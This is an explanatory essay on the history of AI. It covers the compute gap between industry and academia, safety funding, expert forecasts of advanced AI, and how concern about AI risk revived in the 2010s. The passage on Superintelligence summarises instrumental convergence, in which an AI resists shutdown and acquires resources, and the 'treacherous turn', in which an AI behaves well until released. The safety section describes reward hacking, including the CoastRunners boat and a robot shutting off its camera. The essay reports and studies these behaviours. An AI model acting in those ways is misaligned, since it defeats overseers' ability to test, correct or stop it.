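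In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working alone produced 81 per cent. The largest language-type model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, was trained on protein sequences with a government supercomputer, yet it used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the largest industrial model.

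A 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found an even larger shift. Companies' share of the biggest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, a figure that Today in the Markets quotes from Ahmed. The two studies define big models differently, and some of the gap may come from how they treat joint projects, which made up about a fifth of Besiroglu and colleagues' large models. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry also rose, from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

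Price is only part of the explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that a large training run needs engineers who can split the work across many machines and repair it when hardware fails. Companies employ teams for this, while a doctoral student often works alone. Several of the leading companies also own cloud businesses, so their researchers get computing power cheaply. Some academics study questions that don't need much computing power. Among 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as academic teams did. Still, only about 30 per cent of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

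By 2025, companies had almost entirely replaced universities as the makers of notable AI models. Stanford HAI counted 95 such models that year. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent, universities made one, and five were collaborations. OpenAI made 19 that year, while Stanford University, one of the two most productive universities, had made 26 in the whole period since 2014. The count covers models that set records, attract many citations or have historical importance, so it excludes most academic work, which produces methods, measurements and theory.

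### Did research become narrower?

Researchers choose questions partly based on what they can afford to test. Many of the academics Ahmed and his co-authors interviewed had abandoned lines of research because they could not compete with companies.

*A narrowing of AI research* (2020), by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, tracked the variety of topics in published AI papers. Variety grew at first, as people tried deep learning on new problems, then stopped growing and may have begun to shrink. Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than universities. They concentrated on language, vision, information retrieval and the hardware for scaling up deep learning, and did less on health or on ethical and legal questions. Smaller universities seemed to preserve some of the variety. *Who is leading in AI* (2023) notes that papers with company authors get about twice as many citations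 as others, which gives company research extra weight.

Researchers should move towards deep learning if it works much better than the alternatives, even if that narrows the field, just as they left expert systems. The risk is that they move because of the equipment they happen to have. Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this the "hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. She argued that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available chips and software. Convolutional networks lacked suitable hardware for more than 20 years. Hooker's example of an idea that current hardware may be holding back is the capsule network, a later design by Hinton whose operations do not fit neatly into the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do well.

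It is hard to prove that such an idea would have won on other chips. The Transformer suits GPUs well, which could explain its success, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it also needs far fewer operations than a recurrent network. It would probably have won even on hardware that suited both designs equally.

The best argument that universities still matter is that they can study or improve a frontier model without training one. Google released the weights (trained parameters) of its language model BERT in 2018, and academics built a small field around studying what it had learned. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its relatives more than tripled, to 65. Universities also still produce useful methods. In 2022, a Stanford-led group published FlashAttention, which calculates attention while moving far less data inside the GPU, and companies adopted it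 widely.

Falling compute requirements also help universities. If the compute needed for a given ability drops severalfold a year, a university can match today's best models after a few years, though newer models will be better by then. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its developers selected the training data carefully.

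I find this only partly reassuring.

Academics can study only what companies choose to release, and the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 kept their training code private. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a company can steer outside research towards its own interests by choosing which models to release. Researchers without a very large computer still can't answer some questions, such as whether a method works at the largest scale.

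### Money for safety research

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted governments to direct public computing power to work that companies have less reason to do, including research on safety and on how models work internally. Governments have done a little of this. The American budget tables have no separate line for AI safety, and spending totals depend heavily on how it is defined. A broad definition includes DARPA's work on explaining and strengthening AI systems, but the sums are small if the definition covers only research on keeping very capable systems under control.

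In 2023 NSF started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning, partly funded by a private foundation. That year Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests frontier models and funds outside research. In 2025 the institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

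Private donors have provided most of the rest since the first dedicated round of grants in 2015. The largest is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had given roughly $330 million for work on AI risk, including $55 million in 2019 to set up CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. A fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave tens of millions in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November, leaving some researchers without promised grants.

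Philanthropic funding for AI safety came to very roughly $100 million a year by 2023 and 2024. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending that much about every three days on computing for training, experiments and other internal work. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some of that computing supports safety research, and AI companies' own safety teams may well cost more than all the outside grants combined. Companies can also withdraw their support quickly. OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to a new alignment team in July 2023 and dissolved the team ten months later.

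## How did forecasts of advanced AI change?

The case for funding safety research now, rather than later, depends partly on how soon machines might do most human work. Forecasters have usually estimated this by surveying AI researchers. The researchers' combined forecast stayed close to 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. Other forecasters estimated how much computing power such machines might need and when somebody could afford it.

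### What the experts said

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Seventeen per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence in about 20 years, and 25 per cent thought it would take more than 50.

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled people on the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some people chose very distant years. Although the poll began just after AlexNet's victory, more respondents picked cognitive science (48 per cent) than neural networks (40 per cent) when asked which approaches would contribute most.

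Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, set a harder test, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would meet it, and they asked the question again in 2022 and 2023. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, first reported a date of 2059 for the 2022 survey, which the team later corrected to 2060.

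| Asked in | Source | Replies | Response rate | What machines must do | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 352 | 21% | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | part of the same sample | | Every occupation | 2138 |
| 2022 | Grace | 738 | 17% | Every task | 2060 |
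| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2,778 | 15% | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | part of the same sample | | Every occupation | 2116 |

The reply count for 2022 comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, gave a forecast of 2060 for "every or almost every" task, so GPT-2 and AlphaGo Zero seem to have changed few minds.

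ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably changed researchers' forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change.

The newest large survey is harder to compare with earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. In April and May 2026 it asked about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*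 (2026) gives a median date of 2050.

That date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the conditional chance at 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so the unconditional date is around 2057.

The same panel had meanwhile become more impressed with AI. In mid-2025, 38 per cent of the experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely be comparable to electricity's. Nine months later, 53 per cent of the same people thought so.

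### Why wording and response rates matter

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Yet in 2023 the forecast date for "every occupation" was 69 years later than the date for "every task." Even more strangely, 2016 respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to beat people at every task in 74 years, but expected automating the job of AI researcher alone to take about 124 years.

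The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind the difficulties of automating it. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although the question was only about when this would be feasible.

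Forecast dates also depend on whether respondents estimate a year or a probability. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which the chance of success would reach 50 per cent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50 per cent in 34 years. The published date gives both results equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

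Small changes in the definition of advanced AI also affect forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when machines could do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast was 25 years away for 90 per cent of tasks and 50 years for 99 per cent.

Low response rates can skew a survey's results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all researchers expect human-level AI before 2050 and half after. If 20 per cent of the first group reply and 10 per cent of the second, the overall response rate is 15 per cent, as in 2023, but two-thirds of the replies come from people who expect it before 2050.

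Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take part, but their sample overrepresented the most responsive one, people who had attended conferences on general AI in Oxford. This group received a fifth of the invitations but sent 42 per cent of the replies, and its median forecast was 2040, compared with 2048 to 2050 for the other three. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. In his own survey, AI experts gave a median forecast of 2061.

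The later surveys took more care to avoid a biased sample. The 2016 team left the survey's topic out of the invitation and compared respondents with a sample of people who hadn't replied. The non-respondents had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6) and had about 65 per cent more citations. This probably biased the results little, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates respondents gave. The comparison can't rule out that people who think a lot about AI's future were more likely to reply.

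### Brains, budgets and "biological anchors"

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1980s and 1990s that machines would match people roughly when computers matched the brain's processing power, which he expected in the first decades of the 21st century. Ray Kurzweil similarly extrapolated from the falling price of computation and forecast human-level AI for 2029.

Both wrote about the computer needed to run such a mind, but after AlexNet it became clear that training took more computation than running. Carey therefore asked in 2018 how much computation it would take to simulate a brain from birth to age eighteen. Estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP a second, and a middling one of 10¹⁸ gives a total of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Carey claimed only that this much computation might produce an adult's intelligence if the algorithm were as efficient as the brain's.

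Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a full forecast in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*. She estimated when "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might arrive. To do this, she compared the computation needed to train such a system with the most that anyone could afford to use in a training run.

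Cotra assumed that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and that an artificial system would need around ten times as much. The compute needed for training then depends on how many examples the system must learn from and how long it must act before it gets feedback on each one. In round numbers, a system that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and learns from 10¹⁴ examples of 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) each would need 10³⁴ FLOP. The total falls to 10³² if feedback comes after 100 seconds and rises to about 10³⁶ if it takes 12 days.

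Cotra gave most weight to estimates of this type. She also included estimates based on a single human lifetime, the information in the genome, and all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, she assigned 90 per cent of her probability to these "biological anchors" and 10 per cent to the possibility that all of them were much too low.

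**Better methods.** She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

**Cheaper computing.** The computing power that a dollar buys would double every two and a half years.

Somebody would be willing to pay $1 billion for a training run in 2025. The budget would then double every two years until it reached about 1 per cent of national output, and after that it would grow only as fast as the economy.

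A simplified version starts with a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP and assumes that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. It also assumes that the compute needed halves every two and a half years and that the budget stops growing in 2040.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Largest run (FLOP) | Needed with that year's methods (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $1bn | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³³ |
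| 2030 | $5.7bn | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³² |
| 2035 | $32bn | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³² |
| 2040 | $181bn | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3.9 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | $181bn | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10³¹ |

In this version, the largest affordable training run exceeds the required size in 2044. If the requirement starts at 10³² FLOP, the date is 2037; at 10³⁶ it is 2052, and with the evolution figure it falls in the 2070s. Cotra's full model also limited how far chips and methods could improve. It gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and nearly 80 per cent by 2100.

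### Objections and revisions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, attacked the report in 2021 in a long imaginary dialogue. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Bio Anchors*, he argued that what a brain computes reveals very little about what a differently built machine needs. He also expected progress to come from new kinds of methods that nobody could predict, whereas Cotra had assumed smooth improvement. Yudkowsky said that AI would come sooner than the report implied, although his two objections might seem only to make the date more uncertain.

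Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* distinguished "bounding" a date from "pinpointing" it. If today's methods would work given enough compute, an unforeseen better method could only bring the date forward, so the calculation still gives a rough latest date. That is a reasonable use of the model. But Karnofsky had also called it the best available "best guess estimate" method in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and many readers took 2052 as a best guess.

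A more recent critique, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, criticizes the evolution anchor, more than 90 per cent of which is computation by nematode worms. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result. The critique argues that averaging corrects small independent errors but can't fix a process that produces meaningless numbers.

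In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), partly because she thought AI that could speed up AI research might be transformative enough, a lower bar than she had first set.

Alexander revisited the forecast in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a check by John Crox. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute. The simplified model's largest training run for 2025, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is very close to the estimate for Grok 4, but in the model, methods improve only 1.3-fold a year. If they instead improve threefold a year from 2020, and compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the model's forecast moves from 2044 to late 2029. If methods improve sixfold a year, it moves to late 2027.

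Those dates are only as reliable as the 10³⁴ figure they start from, and the 2029 date requires a training run about twice as large as Epoch AI thought likely to be feasible by 2030. Still, they suggest Cotra's date was late mainly because of the growth rates she used. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. His stronger claim, that biology is useless as a guide, remains untested because even on generous assumptions no training run has reached the middle anchors.

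### Time horizons

By 2025 many forecasters had switched to a measure of what models can do. METR, which tests AI models, collects software tasks and times skilled people doing them. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. If a model completes 80 per cent of tasks that take people half an hour, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks, its 50 per cent time horizon is two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

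From 2019 to 2025, METR's horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It later grew roughly tenfold a year, doubling in under four months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's horizons in a model to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates slightly earlier.

METR then had trouble measuring the best models because it can find the 50 per cent point only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. Few tasks in the original collection took a person longer than a working day, and by 2026 the best models could do most of them. Suppose ten tasks take 16 hours each. On the curve above, a model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours, but completing two more by luck would raise the estimate to about 37. Harder tasks are expensive to add because METR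 has to pay a skilled person for a month to time a month-long task once.

The horizon at 80 per cent success is shorter, so it stayed measurable for longer. It was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

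### If compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues asked in 2025 what would happen to the trend if companies could no longer increase their computing power so quickly. They assumed that progress in methods depends on compute and that a model's horizon depends on its effective training compute. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research computing had grown at steady rates since 2019. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates must be proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

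Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. That is 4.3 years if each doubling takes seven months, and 8.6 years if each takes 14. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the doublings happen after progress slows. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the paper forecasts a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years.

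The supporting experiment is small. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods are nearly constant, horizons rose with training compute along a fairly straight line on logarithmic scales, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, delays would be even longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

The main weakness is the assumption that compute is the only bottleneck in research, which rules out AI researchers finding better methods without extra chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50, but they did not model AI doing the research. Another problem for their model is that the horizon has grown faster since 2024, while the growth of the largest training runs did not speed up to match. Slower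 compute growth would probably still delay long-horizon AI, but by less than their dates suggest if AI is speeding up research as much as METR believes.

### How past forecasts have done

No survey's main forecast date has arrived, so only the smaller forecasts can be checked. The years below are medians for the surveys and direct calculations for the compute forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
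| --- | --- | --- |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series (2016 survey) | 2020 | A program beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop worker (2016 survey) | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| Write a good high-school history essay (2016 survey) | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–23 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (2016 survey) | 2050 | 2025 |
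| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (2023 survey) | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 |
| Training run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Carey) | about 2021 | Nearly reached by Grok 4, 2025 |
| Largest training run in 2025 (from Cotra's assumptions) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Experts predicted AI's progress in games reasonably well, were too optimistic about robots, and expected its achievements in mathematics decades too late. Even in August and September 2025, experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Events given that chance should happen one time in ten, and some panellists were allowing for the prize's two-year waiting period. Others argued that the problems needed a kind of creativity that language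 models lacked, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of December 2035, but it had only 17 forecasters and requires publication in a journal and an AI working independently, whereas a mathematician guided the Riemann proof.

In the field's early decades, Herbert Simon, Marvin Minsky and the 17 per cent in the 1972 poll expected far too much within a generation. Since 2016, however, forecasts about language and mathematics have mostly predicted progress too late, including those by people who follow the trends closely. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by December, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she estimates that milestones were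 arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected. Models had finished a *Pokémon* game and got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they were nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given a 20 per cent chance of happening that year.

Compute-based methods have a somewhat better record than expert opinion. Cotra's approach got the size of training runs about right five years ahead, and its explicit assumptions let others find and replace the ones that failed. Expert surveys shifted mainly after the surprise of ChatGPT. But the size of a training run does not show which abilities it will produce, and nothing in the compute forecasts implied that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could plan a wedding. Forecasters also still disagree about when AGI will arrive. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave it an even chance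 by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. That is about 17 years before the expert panel's median that spring, though the two use different definitions.

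## Why did worry about AI's direction return in the 2010s?

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2009 doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines. In January 2017 another group of leading researchers met there and agreed on principles meant to prevent it. Between the two meetings, deep learning had started to work, and some well-known scientists and company founders had begun to talk in public about where it might lead. Nearer forecasts do not explain the change, because surveyed researchers still expected human-level AI around 2060 until after ChatGPT's release.

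### The argument of *Superintelligence*

On 1 May 2014, The Independent published one of the first warnings about AI to reach a wide audience, written by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A film about a superintelligent machine was in cinemas at the time. They wrote that no law of physics stops matter from computing better than a brain does, and repeated I. J. Good's argument that such machines could keep improving their own design. They thought AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all.

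They listed self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as signs of rapid progress. They did not mention neural networks. IBM's *Jeopardy!* program won in 2011, before AlexNet, and deep learning contributed little to its win.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the full argument a few months later. It starts with how fast a machine's intelligence might grow:

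rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Once the machine does most of this work, the effort grows with its ability. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If the difficulty stays constant, every later doubling also takes a year. If the difficulty doubles each time ability doubles, the second doubling takes two years and the third takes four. If the difficulty halves each time, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the doublings after the first take one year in total. This puts Good's unanswered question into a formula, though nobody in 2014 could measure either quantity.

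If growth is fast enough, the first superintelligent machine could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. The future would then depend on the machine's goals. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, and he thought such a machine would be much easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare.

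Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis implies that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would be dangerous. Nearly every final goal gives an agent reason to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. This machine could calculate more digits with more computers. It would also have reason to act against people, because they might switch it off and because their bodies and farmland contain atoms it could use. Bostrom concludes that human extinction is a plausible default outcome unless the designers solve the problem of control beforehand.

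Testing the machine before releasing it might not help. A machine that understands its situation has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its goals, because good behaviour gets it released. Bostrom calls a change in its behaviour once it is strong the "treacherous turn".

*Review of Superintelligence* (2016) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence, which makes his premises unclear. This is a problem for the formula, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. It matters less for the rest of the argument, which requires only a machine far better than people at a few things, such as planning, persuasion and research.

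Bostrom's 2014 book was less accurate about how AI would be built. He mostly imagined machines whose goals programmers would write down. He noted that some neural networks are too opaque for anyone to inspect their plans, and suggested that this might be a reason to avoid them. Companies instead built all their strongest systems from neural networks. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from their training text, so a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi seems a less likely default than it did in 2014. But a model can learn what people value without learning to act on it, and its opacity makes it hard to check whether this has happened.

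Bostrom wrote in his preface that his argument did not depend on any coming breakthrough, but journalists connected it with recent breakthroughs. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, a 2014 interview, presented his warnings alongside Google's purchase of DeepMind and the spread of deep learning to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter.

### DeepMind, Puerto Rico and OpenAI

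Some of the people building the new systems had worried for longer. In 2011, a year before AlexNet, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said that awareness of AI's possible risks was "too low", according to *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), published after Google bought DeepMind.

Google promised DeepMind's founders an ethics and safety board when it bought the company in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who did not take part in the negotiations, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially and that the founders accepted it partly because of the promise of a neutral board. The public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board or what it discussed, so outsiders could not tell whether it restrained Google.

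Tegmark had meanwhile co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. It invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a conference in San Juan in January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so people could speak freely.

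The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signers credited data, processing power and shared theory for successes in tasks such as speech recognition and image classification. They described a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements were worth large sums, which paid for more research. They asked for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do".

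CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) had more than 70 signers at first, including all three founders of DeepMind, and eventually more than 11,000. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did both chairs of the 2009 panel. So did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought fears of superintelligence were foolish. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign because the letter did not mention extinction or claim that the danger was close. The signatures therefore show that safety research had become respectable, but they do not show that the signers accepted Bostrom's argument.

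Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research a few days later. He said he agreed with the "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Almost 300 teams applied for the first grants, and 37 won a total of about $7 million over three years (Tegmark, *And the winners are…*, 2015). Open Philanthropy provided $1,186,000 of this. The average grant was about $190,000. In 2015 alone, companies and investors put roughly 3,600 times as much into AI as the 37 teams received for all three years.

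Musk also helped start OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through a court case.

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders wrote that AI systems had "impressive but narrow capabilities" but might eventually match people at virtually every intellectual task, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*. They found it hard to imagine how much such systems could help society, or damage it "if built or used incorrectly". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted their promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and to spread AI's benefits widely. They planned to publish their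 research and share their patents.

Musk, Altman and other donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, together roughly a seventh of the pledge. The shortfall is part of the reason it turned to Microsoft in 2019.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had hoped that the best researchers would build powerful AI together in one careful project. *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, heard the company's plans, and then backed a rival, which was founded out of fear that one company would control AI. Hassabis thought they had double-crossed him. Musk also had reason to distrust Google, whose co-founder Larry Page had told him it was "speciesist" to worry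 about AI replacing humanity.

### Safety as an experimental subject

Few machine-learning researchers could do much with an argument about machines that take over the world. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described faults that researchers could study in existing systems. Most of the six worked at Google or OpenAI. They used a cleaning robot as their main example:

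- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room and its reward does not depend on vases.
- If it earns its reward for seeing no mess, it might learn to shut off its camera.
- Nobody has time to check everything it does, so it must learn good behaviour from occasional feedback.
- It should experiment with mopping techniques, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
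- Habits it learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office.

That December, OpenAI published a real case of the camera problem, which is known as reward hacking. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a program with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did on average.

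A score had been a poor substitute for what the researchers wanted, so the next step was to learn the goal from people. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a person pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the robot's reward. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do backflips, which nobody had managed to describe in a formula. OpenAI later used this method, which began as safety research, to train ChatGPT to hold a conversation, and ChatGPT drew hundreds of millions of people to AI.

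The Future of Life Institute held its second big conference at Asilomar in January 2017. Musk, Hassabis, LeCun, Etzioni and Bostrom attended, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). The participants voted on a long list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Most concerned research, privacy, responsibility and the sharing of benefits, but five dealt with the long term. One of these was to put strict controls on systems that improve themselves. Another was to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because there was no consensus about them, whereas the 2009 panel had wanted to reassure the public on this point.

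The principles had no means of enforcement. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race, but the companies that endorsed it were already competing with each other to develop AI.

### Open Philanthropy's 10 per cent

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had started as a critic of the people who worried about AI. In 2012 he argued that the Singularity Institute had overlooked the obvious safeguard of building AI as a tool that gives advice and pursues no goals of its own. He assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring the risk. He later wrote that getting to know machine-learning researchers, seeing how they received *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of the Puerto Rico conference had changed his mind.

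In May 2016 he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. Ajeya Cotra later tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

His case drew heavily on recent deep learning. Researchers had made rapid progress in vision, speech and games with fairly similar methods, which suggested that they might not need a new invention for each human ability. The field was also attracting talented people and money. Some of the technical advisers whose judgement he trusted, including Amodei and Olah, also thought that very capable systems might come soon. A colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, examined the failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s and found that fewer researchers had shared them than later writers claimed.

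Karnofsky used judgement, without a model, to estimate a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, and some of the people he consulted already took the risk seriously. If that estimate was right and the technology might cause a disaster, a donor had good reason to spend more on a field that received a few million dollars a year, even though transformative AI was unlikely to arrive by then. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million for a research centre under Russell at Berkeley in 2016, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the second grant.

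Ten years later his 10 per cent looks cautious next to the forecasts on Metaculus.

### Overpopulation on Mars

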